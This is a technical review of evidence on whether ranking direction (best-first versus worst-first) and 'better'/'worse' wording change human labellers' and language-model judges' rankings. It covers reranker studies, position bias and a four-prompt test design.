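As of December 2026, no published study appears to have randomly assigned people to rank AI outputs best-first or worst-first. The evidence on whether direction changes human rankings comes from studies of holidays, transport, health policies and similar subjects. Chatbot answers take longer to read than the options in those studies, and their faults may be harder to spot.

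A suitable experiment would give two groups of labellers the same lists of answers, ask one group to rank best-first and the other worst-first, and record the order in which they fill the places. It should leave out InstructGPT's preliminary ratings, because both groups could then rank the answers by sorting those ratings. The researchers could compare how often each answer takes each place and how often it ranks above each other answer (its win rates). If labellers judge afresh at each stage and follow Luce's formula, the groups will differ in the places but not in the win rates. A difference in win rates would mean that something else had changed, such as labellers' attention or the importance they give to faults.

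Comparing the win rates requires a large sample, however. In the example of labellers who tire after their first decision, answer 1 beats answer 2 in 65.5% of best-first rankings and 62.0% of worst-first rankings. Detecting that difference would take about 3,000 rankings of the same three answers in each group.

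## Language models that do the ranking themselves

Many preference labels now come from language models. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a model that ranks candidate answers costs much less than human annotators, but tends to favour answers in certain positions and answers it wrote itself. Models also make the direction of ranking easier to study, because a researcher can have one model rank the same list hundreds of times in each direction.

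### Writing a ranking one item at a time

To rank four answers labelled 1 to 4, a language model usually writes the labels in order, for example 3, 1, 4, 2. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of each label depends on the prompt and on the labels already written. If the prompt asks for the best answer first, the probability of this ranking is

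P(3) × P(1, given 3) × P(4, given 3, 1) × P(2, given 3, 1, 4)

If the prompt asks for the worst first, the model has to write the same ranking as 2, 4, 1, 3, with probability

P(2) × P(4, given 2) × P(1, given 2, 4) × P(3, given 2, 4, 1)

So the requested direction determines which answer the model chooses first and what each later choice is conditioned on. In best-first ranking, the model picks the top answer before it has written anything. In worst-first ranking, the top answer is whichever one remains after three removals, and a mistake in any of them can eliminate the answer that should have ranked first.

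Each step follows Luce's formula more literally than a human choice does. The model computes a number for every possible next label and, at the standard sampling setting, picks a label with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. If those numbers stayed the same throughout the ranking, a best-first prompt would produce exactly the Plackett-Luce model. A worst-first prompt that flipped their signs would produce exactly the reverse model, and by Luce's theorem the two sets of rankings would differ. In practice the numbers change after every label because they depend on the model's earlier output. The two prompts could then give identical rankings, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

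### Rankers that start from the bottom

In *ListT5*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to sort five passages at a time by relevance to a search query. One version wrote the most relevant passage first and another wrote it last. They expected the second version to do better because it eliminates the less relevant passages first, as a student might cross out wrong options in an exam.

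Across 18 test collections, the worst-first version averaged 50.9 on nDCG@10 and the best-first version averaged 49.4. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and rewards relevant results near the top of the first ten. Worst-first did better on 13 collections and worse on three. More than half of the average gain came from one collection, Arguana, where worst-first scored 48.9 and best-first scored 34.6. Across the other 17, worst-first led by an average of only 0.8 points.

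Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*. They gave nine open models (0.8 to 27 billion parameters) 100 passages per query and repeatedly asked for either the best or the worst remaining passage. Best-first ranking scored 64.5 on the same measure, compared with 56.8 for worst-first, and scored higher with all nine models. With the two smallest models, the worst-first rankings were less accurate than the keyword search that had supplied the passages.

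The models may still have been good at spotting poor passages. A best-first ranker needs only ten good choices to fill the top ten, while a worst-first ranker has to make 90 removals without losing a good passage. If a relevant passage has a 0.5% chance of being removed each time, it has only a 64% chance of reaching the top ten. Li and colleagues also saved one model call per query by letting the keyword search order the last two passages, which are the top two in a worst-first ranking but the bottom two in a best-first ranking. This shortcut probably explains only a small part of the gap.

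An older method in the same experiments, which compares only three passages at a time, is a better test of the models' judgment. With a bubble sort, the largest model scored 73.3 when it picked the best of each three and 71.6 when it picked the worst. The smallest scored 54.5 and 16.1. Since the keyword search alone scored 49.3, the smallest model may often have named the best passage when asked for the worst. One larger model, with 14 billion parameters, still scored 6.7 points lower when picking the worst.

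Training may explain why Yoon and colleagues found an advantage for worst-first. Their model had learned from many examples to write lists starting with the worst item, whereas Li and colleagues changed only the instruction. Lists of five also leave less room for errors to build up.

### Scoring each answer separately

A developer can avoid choosing a direction by asking the model to score each answer separately and sorting the scores. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *Likert or Not* that scales with too few grades caused much of the usual problem with this method, that models seem worse at scoring than at comparing. On one search collection, GPT-4o's separate scores gave an nDCG@10 of 64.5 with two grades and 73.7 with eleven, compared with 74.7 when it wrote rankings. Across four models and ten collections, written rankings were significantly better than eleven-grade scores in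 only 9 of 40 combinations.

However, scoring each answer separately produces many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It tied 3,662 of 7,000 pairs even though the reference judgment preferred one answer. When asked directly which answer in these tied pairs was better, GPT-5 chose one 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Breaking the ties therefore requires asking the model to compare the answers, and the wording of that question can matter.

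### Opposite wordings with one correct answer

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested how comparative words affect simple arithmetic. They wrote 300 pairs of word problems about two people doing something countable, such as spending money or travelling. The model had to answer whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each pair came in 14 versions, some neutral and others containing a question or remark with "more", "less" or "equal". In May 2025, they tested six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the GPT, Claude and Qwen families.

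The main measure was how often a model gave a particular answer when that answer was wrong. With neutral wording and one-word answers, models answered "more" in 26% to 93% of the cases where it was wrong. Adding "more" to the prompt raised this rate for most models, and adding "less" likewise increased wrong answers of "less". Wrong answers of "equal" were rare under neutral wording but reached 94% when the prompt contained that word. When the models reasoned step by step in free text, most error rates fell below 30%.

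Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't fit the pattern. With the cue at the end of the prompt, it wrongly answered "more" 45.5% of the time under neutral wording, 31.5% after a direct question with "less" and 20.2% after one with "more". The design may be partly responsible, because the example questions ask about the first person while the required answer describes the second, and if the first spent less, the second spent more. Shafiei and colleagues noticed a related problem in some structured answers, where the model calculated correctly but stated the result for the wrong person. Some of the measured effect may be confusion about whom the answer describes.

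Elimination tasks test more directly whether a model can choose the worse option. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models two-option multiple-choice questions on science and common sense. After ten worked examples, the models had to name either the correct option or the incorrect one. Every model was less accurate when naming the incorrect option, and some of the smaller ones did worse than guessing. When GPT-3.5 answered without written reasoning, it named different options as correct and incorrect on only 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. When asked for the correct option twice, it gave the same answer at least 97% of the time, so random variation can't explain the inconsistency.

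Some of the written explanations gave reasons why the chosen option was correct, although the task was to find the incorrect one. People may have made a similar mistake in the replications of Shafir's experiment. Errors also accumulated when LLaMA-2 models eliminated several options in a row. In 2025, *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* still described direct elimination as unsuitable for current models. The small gap for the largest model in Li and colleagues' groups of three suggests that this no longer holds for every model.

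Negative wording can also change which errors a model makes. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used questions about social groups that didn't give enough information to answer, so the correct answer was "unknown". Across eight models, answers showed about twice as much stereotyping when the question was worded negatively. On another test, which counted harmful replies to prompts about stereotypes, positive wording led to more harmful replies in all eight. Having the model consider the opposite wording and then revise its answer reduced the difference between wordings on the first test by 92% on average.

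### Asking which answer is worse

None of those results concerns a preference between two acceptable answers. The closest test is by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*. They showed ten models pairs of summaries of the same text and asked which had better coherence or, in a separate prompt, which had worse coherence. A consistent model names one summary as better and the other as worse. They also measured whether the verdict on the "better" question survived when the two summaries swapped places. The table gives the results for five of the models, in per cent:

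| Model | Same verdict after swapping places | "Better" and "worse" answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B | 59.3 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 76.1 | 48.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 72.8 | 84.9 |

On average, the ten models gave compatible answers to the two questions for 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for random answers. Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help. It raised Llama 3's rate to 61.2% but lowered Llama 2's to 40.3%.

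Language models can agree with people more about the worst item than about the best. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), language models and people picked the best and worst texts from sets of four. GPT-4's agreement with one annotator was 0.47 for the best and 0.68 for the worst, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers thought the difference was probably due to the texts they used.

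More recent models are still sensitive to wording when there is no correct answer, but the evidence comes from other kinds of question. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices when the same options were described as gains or as losses. Without further information, the share of safe choices differed by 27 to 79 percentage points between the two wordings. Access to four information cards cut the gap from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 60 to 66. These figures can't be used to estimate the effect of asking which option is "better" or "worse", because switching from gains to losses changes the description of the options as well as the question.

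### Separating direction from position

Language-model judges can have a strong position bias. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) compared pairs of wrong answers and found that GPT-4o kept its preference in 60% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 13%. Choosing at random each time would give 50%, so GPT-3.5's result suggests that position decided most of its verdicts. The bias also appears in longer lists. When Yoon and colleagues placed one relevant passage among four irrelevant ones, GPT-4 found it 95.9% of the time when it came first but 71.4% when it came last.

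To balance out position bias, developers often run each comparison in both orders and combine the results, a remedy that *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also describes. But doing this with only one wording can't show whether the wording itself affects the results. Liu and colleagues' comparison of "better" and "worse" can't isolate that effect either, because position bias changes the result.

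Suppose a judge compares responses X and Y, shown as A and B. The table gives the response that three faulty judges would seem to prefer:

| Question | X shown as | Always answers "A" | Favours whatever comes first | Prefers X but treats "worse" as "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | A | X | X | X |
| Which is better? | B | Y | Y | X |
| Which is worse? | A | Y | X | Y |
| Which is worse? | B | X | Y | Y |

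A judge that always favours the first response would score 100% on Liu and colleagues' comparison of the two questions, because it would always name the first response as better and the second as worse. A judge that always answers "A" would score 0%, because it would name the same response as both better and worse, even though this error has nothing to do with the meaning of "worse". Llama 2's combination of 84.0% and 59.3% may partly reflect a preference for one position.

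Using all four prompts separates the three faults. After averaging over the two positions, only the last judge supports X more often under one question than under the other. *Language Model Council* (2024) used nearly this design, with five repetitions of an original prompt and five of a trivially reworded one, each in both orders. Replacing the reworded prompt with the opposite question would test the effect of direction. Keeping all three prompts would also provide a baseline, which is useful because verdicts on close pairs are unstable even when the direction stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeated comparisons often gave different winners when the judge's separate scores for the two answers were almost equal.

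For longer lists, the researcher would ask for best-first and worst-first rankings of the same answers in many shuffled input orders. Qiao and colleagues describe a procedure that would suit this, although their purpose was different. It shuffles the list, divides it into groups and rotates the groups, so that each item appears in different parts of the prompt. The researcher would also need to handle incomplete lists carefully, because programs commonly add any items the model left out to the end of its list, in their input order. In a worst-first list the end is the top of the ranking, so the omitted items would be counted as the model's favourites and ranked by their input position.

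### From correct answers to preferences

Tests with known correct answers show which question caused a model's error. Without a known answer, as when a model contradicts itself about two summaries, nobody can tell which of its answers reflects its usual judgment. A model that often names the correct option when asked for the incorrect one is unlikely to do better when asked for the worse of two chatbot answers.

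Success on such tests is weaker evidence, because a model that is consistent on one task may not be on another. Besides having ten models compare summaries, Liu and colleagues asked them which of two events in a short story happened later or earlier, a question that usually has a correct answer. The correlation between consistency on the two tasks, calculated from their published figures, is only about 0.18. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the answer format also differed between tasks, with "yes" or "no" for events and "A" or "B" for summaries. DeepSeek V2 was the most consistent model on both tasks, while Llama 2 13B came second on summaries and second to last on events. A developer who wants to collect "worst" labels from a model should therefore run the four-prompt test on the kind of answers the model will judge.
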